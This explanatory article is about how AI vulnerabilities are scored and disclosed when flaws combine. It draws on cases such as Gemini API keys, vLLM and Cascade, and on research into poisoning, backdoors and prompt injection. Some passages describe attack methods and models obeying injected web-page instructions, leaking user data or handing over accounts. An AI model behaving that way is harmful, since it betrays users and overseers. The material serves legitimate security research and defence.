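# Scoring and disclosing AI vulnerabilities that become serious in combination

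## How software flaws are scored and disclosed, and what is different about AI

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security defects in software to the people who can fix them. Vulnerability scoring rates how serious each defect is, so that those people know what to fix first. Both practices developed around single defects, each with its own report, catalogue number, score and fix. Some defects in artificial intelligence (AI) models, and in products built on them, fit that pattern badly because they do little harm alone but supply something another attack needs or make that attack more likely to work.

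Google received a report of such a case in November 2025. Google Cloud customers who put a map on a website paste a short string, an API key, into the page, where any visitor can read it. For over a decade, Google told developers that these keys were not secret, since a key only identified the project to bill. Then Google launched Gemini, its family of AI models, and accepted the same keys for access to Gemini's programming interface. Once anyone on a team enabled that interface for a project, every unrestricted key in the project gave access to it, and nobody warned the people who had published the keys. A stranger who copied a map key from a web page could read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the owner's account. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Joe Leon, reports that a search of a public archive of web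 pages found 2,863 live keys of this kind, some of them Google's own.

Leon's employer, Truffle Security, reported the problem on 21 November. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google's documentation treated the visible key as harmless, and its first reviewers did not see a defect in the combination either. Truffle Security then sent examples from Google's own websites, including a key that had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini interface existed. On 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug and raised its severity. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. It also relays developers' accounts of unexpected bills. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key being stolen.

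### One vulnerability from discovery to publication

A flaw, in the broad sense, is any reproducible defect in an AI model or the product around it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone breach a system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether the system works at all). People who find vulnerabilities normally follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. Truffle Security, for example, gave Google 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, publishes a manual for this work called the *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix.

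A vulnerability in WinRAR, a program for packing and unpacking archive files, went through these phases in the summer of 2025. On 18 July, researchers at the security company ESET noticed an archive with odd file paths inside it. They worked out that a malicious archive could place files in folders the user had not chosen, and so get an attacker's code to run. By then, a hacking group called RomCom was already sending such archives to companies in Europe and Canada. ESET wrote to WinRAR's developer on 24 July. The developer released a corrected test version the same day and the finished version on 30 July. Deployment then depended on users installing it.

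Validation took less than a day at WinRAR. A larger company may have a contractor validate reports, and a mistake by the contractor can get a report closed before the company has read it. The security firm PromptArmor found that OpenAI's viewer for conversation logs could leak data, but after four follow-ups its report was closed as "Not applicable". According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the outside firm Bugcrowd had triaged the report and OpenAI had not seen it. OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability after PromptArmor published its findings.

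The WinRAR vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-8088 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The catalogue has several hundred thousand entries, too many for one office to write, so the CVE Program authorises vendors, researchers and national response teams to assign identifiers as numbering authorities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first chance to assign an identifier to the authority whose remit fits best, often the maker of the product. If the maker is not an authority and will not request an identifier, the finder can apply to MITRE, an assigner of last resort.

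ESET, as an authority, assigned this identifier itself. According to the official record, ESET's *Path traversal vulnerability in WinRAR* (2025), ESET reserved the number on 23 July, the day before it contacted the developer, and published the record on 8 August. On 12 August CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The CVE Program does not require a fix before an identifier is issued. Once an authority has publicly disclosed an identifier it assigned, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

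### The CVSS score

ESET's record also carries a severity score of 8.4 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) explains how to produce a score. An analyst, who usually works for the vendor or for the body that published the record, chooses a value for each of eleven base metrics, and those values determine the score.

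| Base metric | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get to the system | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must defeat a built-in defence | Low, High |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on conditions in how the system happens to run | None, Present |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
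| User interaction (UI) | Whether some other person must take part | None, Passive, Active |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the system that has the vulnerability | None, Low, High |
| Impact on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | The same three losses in any other system | None, Low, High |

Attack complexity is High when the attacker must get past a security measure or first obtain a secret specific to the target. Attack requirements are Present when the obstacle was not put there for security. For example, the attack may work only if two operations happen to run in a certain order, or only if the attacker sits on the network path between the victim and a server. Version 3.1 combined both kinds of obstacle in one metric with one penalty, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023)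 gives as the reason for separating them.

Whether a component counts as part of the vulnerable system or as a subsequent system depends on its purpose. A database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker, so damage to either is damage to the vulnerable system. Damage to another product that the speaker can reach counts as damage to a subsequent system.

FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. It has them count only what the attacker gains. If someone who could already read a file can now also change it, analysts score a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality.

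The chosen values make up a string called a vector, and anyone who publishes a score must publish its vector too. The vector for the WinRAR vulnerability opens with `CVSS:4.0/AV:L/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A`, which gives the CVSS version and the five metrics that describe the attack. The attack vector is local, attack complexity is low, there are no attack requirements, the attacker needs no privileges, and a user must take an active part. The impact metrics that follow are `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H` for the vulnerable system, meaning a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and `SC:N/SI:N/SA:N` for subsequent systems, meaning no loss. FIRST classes malicious documents as local, even when they arrive by email, because the attack happens when the victim opens the file on their own machine.

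Converting the vector to a score of 8.4 depends on expert judgement. Counting both base and optional metrics, there are about 15 million possible vectors but only 101 possible scores. FIRST's working group sorted the vectors into 270 sets and asked experts to compare the sets for severity. It then ranked the sets with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rank players from the results of their games. Five members of the group marked where in that ranking each severity band should begin, and the group averaged their answers. Within each band, a clustering procedure merged sets of similar rank until they fitted the available scores. A final adjustment ensures that every change of a metric moves the score by at least 0.1. Because the scores are based on a ranking of expert opinion, an 8.4 does not mean that a flaw is twice as severe as one scored 4.2.

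*Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the bands as Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). The standards agency NIST runs the NVD, which builds on the CVE catalogue. NIST used to add its own score to every record. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer routinely add a score where the assigning authority had already supplied one (NIST, 2026). For many vulnerabilities, the only official score will now come from the vendor or the finder.

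A CVSS base score measures severity, which is a property of the vulnerability itself. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm in a particular setting. RomCom's campaign raised the risk of using WinRAR for the companies it targeted, and companies without WinRAR faced no risk from the flaw, but the base score was 8.4 for all of them. FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. It provides further metrics for current threats and local conditions, which the organisation running the software has to fill in, and its guide also gives advice on vulnerabilities that attackers chain together.

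### Where AI flaws differ

Many flaws in AI products are scored and disclosed in the same way as other software flaws. In January 2026, CERT/CC published *The Librarian does not secure its interface*, a note on an AI assistant that manages people's email and calendars. The assistant's internal tools let a logged-in user reach the administrative console and scan the company's internal network. The CVE Program forbids its authorities to base a decision about an identifier solely on whether a product uses AI. Difficulties arise when the defect lies in how the model behaves.

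A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as a forbidden question presented as dialogue for a character in a play. Because the model chooses its words partly by chance, the same wording can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a vendor can learn little from one success about how often the problem will occur. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports. As part of that form, it recommends that anyone reporting a flaw in a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears.

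One flaw may also appear in several developers' models. In ordinary software, this usually happens because code was copied. The WinRAR vulnerability affected other programs that included WinRAR's unpacking component, and their makers could find out by checking which components they used. Longpre and Appel observe that AI flaws often transfer between similar systems. This can happen even when developers share no files, and a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

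Fixing a flaw is also different for AI. WinRAR's developer corrected the program within a day. A model's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs or limit what it can reach, but some attacks may still get through. One example is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a web page with a fake security notice addressed to AI assistants. Anthropic's model Claude read the page through its web-browsing tool, followed the notice and gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped this leak by removing one of the tool's abilities, but the change did not make the model better at distinguishing a web page's text from what its user wants.

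The CVE Program advises the authorities that assign its identifiers not to count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but it seems to cover a filter that stops most, though not all, harmful requests. If so, a working jailbreak could go without an identifier.

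A model can also cause harm that does not involve confidentiality, integrity or availability. Longpre and Appel's examples include bad mental health advice and non-consensual sexual images, neither of which requires a break-in. A flaw that causes such harm may be reproducible and serious but still not meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability, and AI developers' bug bounty programmes often cover only security flaws.

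A flaw in an AI model can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it takes actions through tools such as email, files or code execution. Meta gave its support chatbot the ability to make changes to Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers say they broke into prominent accounts by asking the chatbot to change the email address attached to each one. Their claims coincided with takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora. If their claims are true, the flaw was that the chatbot would give someone control of an account they did not own. Each takeover was an incident, meaning an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred, but the flaw existed before the first takeover.

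## What it means for one flaw to make another worse

In the Google case, the public keys and the AI interface that accepted them caused harm only together. In other combinations, one flaw may give an attacker the access that a second flaw requires, or it may only improve the odds of an attack that already works sometimes. The difference matters to a vendor because it determines how much harm remains after fixing one flaw.

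### Links, amplifiers and joint effects

A required link is a flaw that meets a precondition of the next step in an attack. Suppose an AI assistant runs commands only for logged-in staff, and a flaw in the login page lets strangers in. Strangers as well as staff can then exploit a second flaw in how the assistant runs commands. Flaws connected this way form a chain, and their order matters because the stranger has to get past the login page first. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, had several links of this kind.

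An amplifier makes another attack more likely, easier or more harmful, but the attack can work without it. For example, a chatbot's error messages might reveal which word set off its filter. People could get past the filter without the messages, but they would need more attempts.

A joint effect is harm that neither flaw can cause alone, as with the Google keys. Some chains also have joint effects, because each of their links is harmless in isolation. The terms overlap because "link" describes how flaws connect and "joint effect" describes the resulting harm. The Google case was a joint effect without a sequence, because the harm was the same whether a customer published the key or enabled Gemini first.

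A tester can tell a required link from an amplifier by removing the flaw and running the attack again. If the attack never works, the flaw was required, at least for that route. If it still works occasionally, the flaw was an amplifier. With AI models this takes many runs, since an attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts will usually fail all of the first ten and seem impossible.

Cascading failures and duplicate reports resemble these relations but differ from them. In a cascading failure, one component fails and overloads or disables others that depend on it, as when a power line trips and neighbouring lines take on too much load. No attacker has to plan the steps, and the components that fail later may have no defect. Duplicate reports describe the same defect, so one repair closes both, whereas repairing one defect in a chain leaves the others in the code.

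A risky deployment can also make a flaw more harmful. A company that connects a model to its payroll system increases the harm a prompt injection could do there, even though the connection may work as designed. This raises the company's risk but doesn't change the flaw's technical severity. Deployment risk is harder to separate from technical severity when the vendor turns the connection on by default, because the vendor could correct the default for every customer at once.

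### Chains and composites in MITRE's catalogue

Software security already has names for two of these patterns. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, whereas the CVE catalogue lists individual vulnerabilities in specific products.

MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, last updated in October 2026, defines a chain as a sequence of separate weaknesses in which one can directly create the conditions for the next. In its main example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too big for the number format and wraps round to a small value (an integer overflow). The program therefore reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow). MITRE calls the first weakness "primary" and the second "resultant". This chain is one of three common enough to have their own entries. Another begins with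 an incomplete list of forbidden inputs and ends with an attacker's script running in a web page.

A composite is a set of weaknesses that must all be present at the same time for a vulnerability to arise. One of the four composites in the catalogue is symlink following, in which an attacker plants a shortcut that makes a program open the wrong file. The attack depends on predictable file names, loose permissions and a gap in timing that the attacker can exploit. According to MITRE, removing any one weakness from a composite eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

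A CWE chain therefore corresponds to a series of required links, and a composite to a joint effect. The two categories overlap in the catalogue, where several weaknesses appear in both lists. A composite can also be the last step of a chain. For example, a badly configured cookie can lead to cross-site request forgery, a composite in which one website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another.

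Amplifiers fit less well. MITRE does mention weaknesses that are not essential to a composite but change its nature, such as an error in handling a special character, which can widen the range of files an attacker reaches through a path traversal flaw like the one in WinRAR. But the relationships MITRE describes for these entries record only that one weakness can precede another or that a composite requires it, so they don't cover a weakness that merely improves an attacker's odds.

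The catalogue was also built to explain how a vulnerability arises inside a piece of software, but an attack on an AI product may combine vulnerabilities from several vendors. Only one entry in the list of chains names generative AI. In that entry, insecure settings for how a model generates its output can lead to a product that does not behave as specified. An arrow from one weakness to another shows that the first can lead to the second, but not how often. For flaws in AI models, frequency is often the main thing a vendor needs to know.

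### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Flaw B allows an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, and each success causes the victim a loss of 100. Flaw A does nothing alone, but it raises the attack's success rate to 60%. The expected loss is the chance of success multiplied by the loss from a successful attack.

| Flaws present | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
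| Neither | 0% | 0 |
| A only | 0% | 0 |
| B only | 5% | 5 |
| A and B | 60% | 60 |

A causes no loss on its own, so its standalone severity is zero. Its marginal effect when B is already present is 60 − 5 = 55. An analyst who scores A alone will therefore miss that it turns a minor problem into a serious one.

B's marginal effect when A is present is 60. The two marginal effects add up to 115, almost twice the total loss of 60, because each includes the 55 that arises only when both flaws are present. To get shares that add up to 60, that 55 has to be divided between the flaws. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages each flaw's marginal effect over the orders in which the flaws could appear. A adds 0 if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, while B adds 5 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second.

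Share of A = (0 + 55) / 2 = 27.5

Share of B = (5 + 60) / 2 = 32.5

These shares could be used to split a bug bounty between two finders, but they are a poor guide to repairs. Fixing B removes the whole loss of 60, and fixing A removes 55 of it, twice A's share. The vendor should start with A if A is an ordinary bug that a programmer can correct in an afternoon and B is a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate.

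The example assumes a single attempt, but attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose an amplifier raises *p* from 1% to 10%, a difference of 9 percentage points. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 88%, a difference of 70 points.

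Retries can also shrink an amplifier's effect, because an attacker who can keep trying has less need of it. In the example with A and B, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time without A and almost always with it. If the victim can lose the 100 only once, A's marginal effect falls from 55 to about 36. A measured effect therefore means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker gets. The figures for 20 attempts also assume that the attempts are independent, but they may all fail for the same reason, or early failures may alert the defender.

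### Data poisoning and membership inference

A membership inference attack works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a medical trial, the answer could reveal a patient's diagnosis. Data poisoning means adding harmful records to the training data, usually to make the model perform worse. Researchers had mostly studied the two attacks separately until Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) asked in *Truth Serum* whether an attacker could learn about other people's records by adding records to the dataset.

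Researchers trained 128 image classifiers, each on a random half of a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures, and picked 250 pictures as targets. They then ran an existing attack that infers whether a picture was in the training data, with and without poisoned records in that data. They set the attack so that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the pictures that were not in the training data. Without poisoning, it recognised 7% of the targets that were in the training data, and with eight poisoned records per target, it recognised 59%.

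Poisoning was an amplifier here, because the inference attack sometimes worked without it. In a separate test, an attacker tried to guess a six-digit secret from a language model's training text, and poisoning reduced the median number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning did little visible damage of its own. When the researchers attacked all 250 pictures at once, with up to 4,000 poisoned records, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 92% to 88%.

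The effect of poisoning varied widely between records, which the average does not show. Tramèr and colleagues compared the 5% of pictures that were easiest to identify without poisoning with the 5% that were hardest. The attack already recognised 73% of the easy ones, and poisoning barely changed that. It recognised only 0.1% of the hard ones, no better than guessing, until four poisoned records per target raised this to 43%. The combination therefore added the most risk for people whose data had seemed safest, and for their pictures poisoning was close to a required link. Whether a flaw counts as an amplifier or a link can thus depend on the victim.

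Poisoning did not always strengthen the attack. One way of choosing the poisoned records made the attack less accurate than it was without poisoning. In another test, the researchers limited how much any single example could influence training. Under that limit, adding more than one poisoned record per target weakened the attack.

Later studies tested other versions of the pairing. The attacker in *Truth Serum* has to get records into the victim's training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) instead tampered with a model that the victim downloads and then trains further on private data. In their test with a language model and hospital records, the tampering raised the share of training records that the attack recognized from 2.4% to 93.3%, with 1% of absent records wrongly identified as training records. In a similar test with an image model, the tampering barely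 changed the finished model's accuracy (74.8%, against 75.0% without it), so a victim who checked only accuracy would have had no warning.

*Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) reports that backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, affected the error rates of membership inference less than poisoning did. Poisoning can also work against the person trying to infer membership, and *What Really is a Member?* (2025) covers its use to discredit their results.

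*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of the later studies for measuring combinations. It examines what happens when the training data contains close copies of a record, such as the same news story on several websites. The study compares four conditions: the record present or absent, with its near-duplicates present or absent. It then calculates an interaction term, which is the change in the record's effect when near-duplicates are added. The table in the invented example has the same four conditions, with flaws in place of records, and its interaction term is (60 − 5) − (0 − 0) = 55.

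Leaving out one of the four conditions can ruin a test. Liu and colleagues calibrated a standard inference method on news articles in the usual way, without near-duplicates in the training data. It should have mistaken 1% of absent articles for training data, but when near-duplicates were present it mistook 99.7%. On images, added records could raise or lower the inference score, which ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect inference. Faithful near-duplicates cut the score for vulnerable pictures from 0.55 to 0.11, while records with conflicting labels, the kind used in *Truth Serum*, raised it by 0.24.

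### A fine-tuning interface and prompt injection

In *Truth Serum*, the amplifier was itself an attack, but an amplifier can also be a product feature working as intended. AI companies let developers fine-tune their models, which means training them further on the developer's own examples. The fine-tuning interface reports the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the developer wants. Developers need this number to tell whether training is working.

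Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that the loss could also guide someone writing prompt injections. They measured how often Google's Gemini models obeyed 40 injections from a public benchmark. Then they ran an automated search for surrounding text that would make each injection more effective, using the reported loss to choose between candidates. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss.

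| Model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with the reported loss | Difference due to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using text found on 1.5 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash rose by 37.8 points overall, but the control, which used random numbers, accounted for 16.3 of those. The remaining 21.5 points are the marginal effect of the loss. Part of the control's rise may come from the scoring, which kept the best result for each injection over many rounds and so gave even a random search many chances to succeed.

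The effect almost disappears on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Labunets and colleagues tested that model with text they had found on 1.5 Flash, rather than searching against it directly. This text worked 89% of the time, but text from the random search worked nearly as well, and the gap is within the margin of error. The newer model was easier to attack overall, but the loss contributed little. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of current products.

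The researchers told Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted two of the interface's settings so that the loss no longer revealed enough about individual inputs. This removed the amplifier but left the underlying weakness, as fixing A would in the invented example. The control results give a rough idea of what remained: a search without any useful loss still succeeded 43.8% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

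It is debatable whether the reported loss was a flaw. Labunets and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between usefulness and security, and the new limits took some control away from ordinary developers. But the loss had a measurable effect on a real attack, and Google could reduce that effect much more easily than it could make its models immune to prompt injection.

### Cascade and the problem of multiplying success rates

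Longer combinations are harder to measure. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate attack chains, rather than cascading failures, in products that use several models, databases and software tools together. They collected about 100 papers on attacks against AI models and about 100 CVE entries for AI software, added known hardware weaknesses, and built a system that searches for ways to combine them.

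Their main example is a chatbot with three parts. A query enhancer rewrites each request, a guardrail model checks whether the request is safe, and a generator writes the answer. To get a harmful answer from the generator, the attacker first crashes the enhancer through an ordinary software vulnerability. Because the enhancer is optional, requests then bypass it unchanged. Next, a hardware fault alters the guardrail's memory so that it wrongly classifies the request as safe. Finally, a jailbreak gets the generator to comply. The jailbreak relies on exact wording, which the enhancer would have changed if it had still been running.

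The researchers tried three versions of the memory fault on 50 harmful requests, and the guardrail let through 72%, 82% or 94% of them. The jailbreak worked on 82%. For the chance of causing the fault, they used rates of 97.3% and 99.3% from two earlier papers on hardware attacks. They multiplied the three rates to get about 77% in the best case (0.993 × 0.94 × 0.82) and about 57% in the worst.

Multiplying rates in this way assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. But the requests that get past a damaged guardrail might also be the ones the generator is most likely to answer, or least likely. If 72% of requests get past the guardrail and 82% get past the generator, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 54% to 72%, while multiplication gives 59%. Methods that score whole attack paths have the same problem.

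The 77% figure also includes no rate for crashing the enhancer, so it is accurate only if that always works. It applies only to attackers who can run programs on the same physical machine as the guardrail. An attacker without that access would have to find another way to alter the guardrail's memory.

Some requests may not need the hardware fault, even though it appears to be a required link. In a separate test, Banerjee and colleagues found that the guardrail blocked 63% of the harmful requests that the generator failed to refuse, so more than a third would have got through an undamaged guardrail. Over many requests, the fault is therefore an amplifier. Their table of success rates has no row for the attack with the guardrail intact, so nobody can calculate how much the fault adds. *Cascade* shows that such chains are plausible, but not how much each flaw contributes.

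### Joint effects between models that seem safe

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made the comparison that *Cascade* lacks. They paired a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker model that often accepts them. The task was to write a working program with a deliberate security hole. They tested 300 variants of it, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B, the weaker one, succeeded at most 3% of the time. When Claude wrote a sound program and Llama added the hole, they succeeded 43% of the time.

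To check whether splitting the task was enough by itself, the researchers also had each model do both halves. Llama 2 70B still reached only 3%, so most of the 43% came from combining the models.

The same procedure gave different results with other model pairings. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, so the stronger model was an amplifier for Mistral. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31% with Opus and did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model in the same family as Opus, than it did alone.

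This joint effect is awkward to report as a vulnerability because Claude 3 Opus did nothing wrong in answering a benign programming question. A report to its developer could accurately describe the combined result without identifying any defect to repair.

Some joint effects arise because someone has tampered with the parts. Developers sometimes merge several fine-tuned models into one to combine their skills without further training. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made source models that were benign separately but severely misaligned once merged. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a backdoored model from components that seemed harmless. A developer who tested each component but not the merged model could miss either problem.

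### Does every flaw amplify something?

If "amplifier" means any flaw that makes another attack more likely, nearly every flaw qualifies. An error message that reveals a version number saves an attacker a little time, and so does a chatbot that describes its own filters too freely. A vendor that investigated every such pairing would have little time left for repairs, and the label would no longer distinguish flaws worth fixing from trivial ones.

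Experiments confirm that amplifiers vary widely in how much they help an attack. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where one of four attacks on image classifiers could support another, and they describe four pairings as effective. In one, an attacker trying to infer a hidden attribute of a picture first estimates how common that attribute was in the training data. On one classifier, this estimate raised the attack's accuracy from 50%, the same as guessing, to 89%. In another pairing, similar knowledge raised the accuracy of membership inference only from 63.1% to 66.9%.

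Even the impressive result depended on the target. When Liu and colleagues ran the attribute attack on a different type of classifier trained on the same pictures, the attack was already 91% accurate without support and reached 93% with it. A list of amplifiers that omitted the target and the baseline would make these two results look alike.

The objection is a sound criticism of the bare definition, but a threshold on measured marginal effect answers most of it. A flaw would count as an amplifier only when someone had named the attack it supports, run that attack with and without the flaw while keeping everything else the same, and found a difference larger than both an agreed minimum and the random variation between runs. Where possible, the comparison should replace the flaw with something useless, as Labunets and colleagues did with random numbers.

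Suppose a flaw counts as an amplifier only if it makes another worse by at least 10 percentage points, an illustrative threshold. The fine-tuning loss would then count for the two Gemini models that the researchers attacked directly, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Poisoning in *Truth Serum* would far exceed the threshold on average, while the improvement in membership inference from 63.1% to 66.9% would fall below it.

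Percentage points are only a rough unit, because a three-point increase may matter a great deal if the attack drains bank accounts but very little if it produces a rude poem. Ratios can also mislead. A flaw that raises an attack's chance of success from one in a million to ten in a million multiplies it by ten but hardly changes the danger. Expected loss over a realistic number of attempts is a better basis for the threshold, but it requires an estimate of the harm, which a researcher outside the company may not be able to make.

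A threshold can also fail when testers examine flaws one at a time. Suppose a third flaw, C, gives an attacker exactly the same help as A in the invented example. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other remains, so each has a measured marginal effect of zero. Removing both cuts the expected loss from 60 to 5. Small amplifiers can also accumulate without any of them meeting the threshold. Five flaws that each add 4 points to the same attack would all fall below a 10-point minimum, though together they might add 20. Testers can catch both cases by also removing all the suspected amplifiers at once and measuring how often the attack still works.

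## Attack chains found in AI products

Researchers who break into a commercial product usually show that the whole attack works but don't rerun it with one flaw removed. For chains in real AI products, the best substitute for that test is the CVE records and advisories, where analysts describe what each flaw allowed and how severe they judged it. Readers can also use the severity scores to check whether the individual flaws were minor, and in at least one well-known chain most of them were not.

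### One leak, scored 9.8 in February and 5.3 in June

vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server and answers requests to them. From version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, anyone who sent vLLM a broken image got back an error message containing a memory address, the position of some of the program's data in the server's memory. The address contains no customer data and no part of the model. It helps only an attacker who already has a way to corrupt the server's memory and needs to know where to aim. Operating systems make aiming hard by placing a program's data at random positions, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR). According to the CVE Program's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the leak cut the number of positions an attacker had to try from about 4 billion to about 8.

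The memory corruption came from FFmpeg, a video library that vLLM used through another component. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000 images could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. With both flaws, a stranger could make a server fetch a malicious video and then run commands on that server. vLLM's developers published an advisory in February 2026, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE as *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026). They warned that a default installation requires no login, but said that servers without a video model were not affected.

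To stop the leak, the developers used a function that removes memory addresses from error messages. On 9 January they applied it to the part of vLLM that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Six days later they added a part that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, but they did not apply the function to its error messages. Additions in March and May had the same omission. Kai Aizen, a security researcher, noticed and reported it. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces Aizen's report and chronology. On 22 June GitHub, which had assigned the first identifier, published a second record, the CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026).

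| Flaw | What it gave an attacker | Role | Score and scorer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address leak, as reported in June (CVE-2026-54236) | The position of data in memory | Amplifier | 5.3, Medium (GitHub) | Fix in the 0.23.1 release candidate |
| Overflow in FFmpeg (CVE-2025-9951) | A way to corrupt memory | Required link | 7.2, High (Google) | Not specified in vLLM's advisory |
| Leak and overflow together, as reported in February (CVE-2026-22778) | Control of the server | Whole chain | 9.8, Critical (GitHub and Red Hat) | Leak closed in 0.14.1, but only on some routes |

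The 9.8 and the 5.3 both use CVSS version 3.1, so they are directly comparable. Their vectors match on everything about how the attack is carried out and differ only in impact. In February GitHub recorded high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and in June it recorded only a low loss of confidentiality. The entire 4.5-point difference therefore comes from counting the overflow. CISA, which adds its own assessment to CVE records, similarly judged the technical impact "total" in the first record and "partial" in the second. Aizen's own report also rates the leak 5.3, so the lower score was not a vendor playing down a finding.

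Whether 5.3 was the right score for the leak in June depends on whether vLLM still contained the vulnerable decoder, and the June record doesn't include that information. The February advisory lists three code changes, two that clean up error messages and one with no description. If the third change replaced the decoder, attackers could no longer combine the leak with the decoder flaw by June, and a medium score was reasonable. If it didn't, anyone running a video model on the affected versions was still exposed to the February attack, and the score made the problem look much smaller than it was.

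The overflow, listed in NVD's *CVE-2025-9951 Detail*, is the required link. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes the vLLM vulnerability as dependent on the overflow and the leak as making the attack more reliable. The leak is therefore an extreme amplifier. With the leak, if each attempt independently has a one-in-eight chance of hitting the right position, 20 attempts have a 93% chance of at least one success. Without it, 20 attempts have about a one-in-200-million chance.

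An analyst should also consider the leak when assessing the overflow. Google rated the overflow's attack complexity High, which fits an attack that has to get past ASLR, but the leaked address removes nearly all of that defence. Fixing the overflow ends this particular attack, while fixing the leak makes it impractical and also gives some protection against the next memory flaw found in a video or image library.

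### A rejected report on Anthropic's Git server

vLLM's leak at least received an identifier and a fix when Aizen reported it. Two flaws in a tool from Anthropic initially received neither.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools through small programs called servers. Anthropic's Git server lets an assistant work with repositories, the folders where the program Git keeps code and its history. A user could confine the server to one repository, but the security firm Cyata found that the server didn't check requests against that setting. The server would also turn any folder on the machine into a repository. Together, these flaws meant that a malicious web page or document could cause an assistant that read it to open private files elsewhere on the user's computer. The contents reached the model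 but did not go directly to the attacker.

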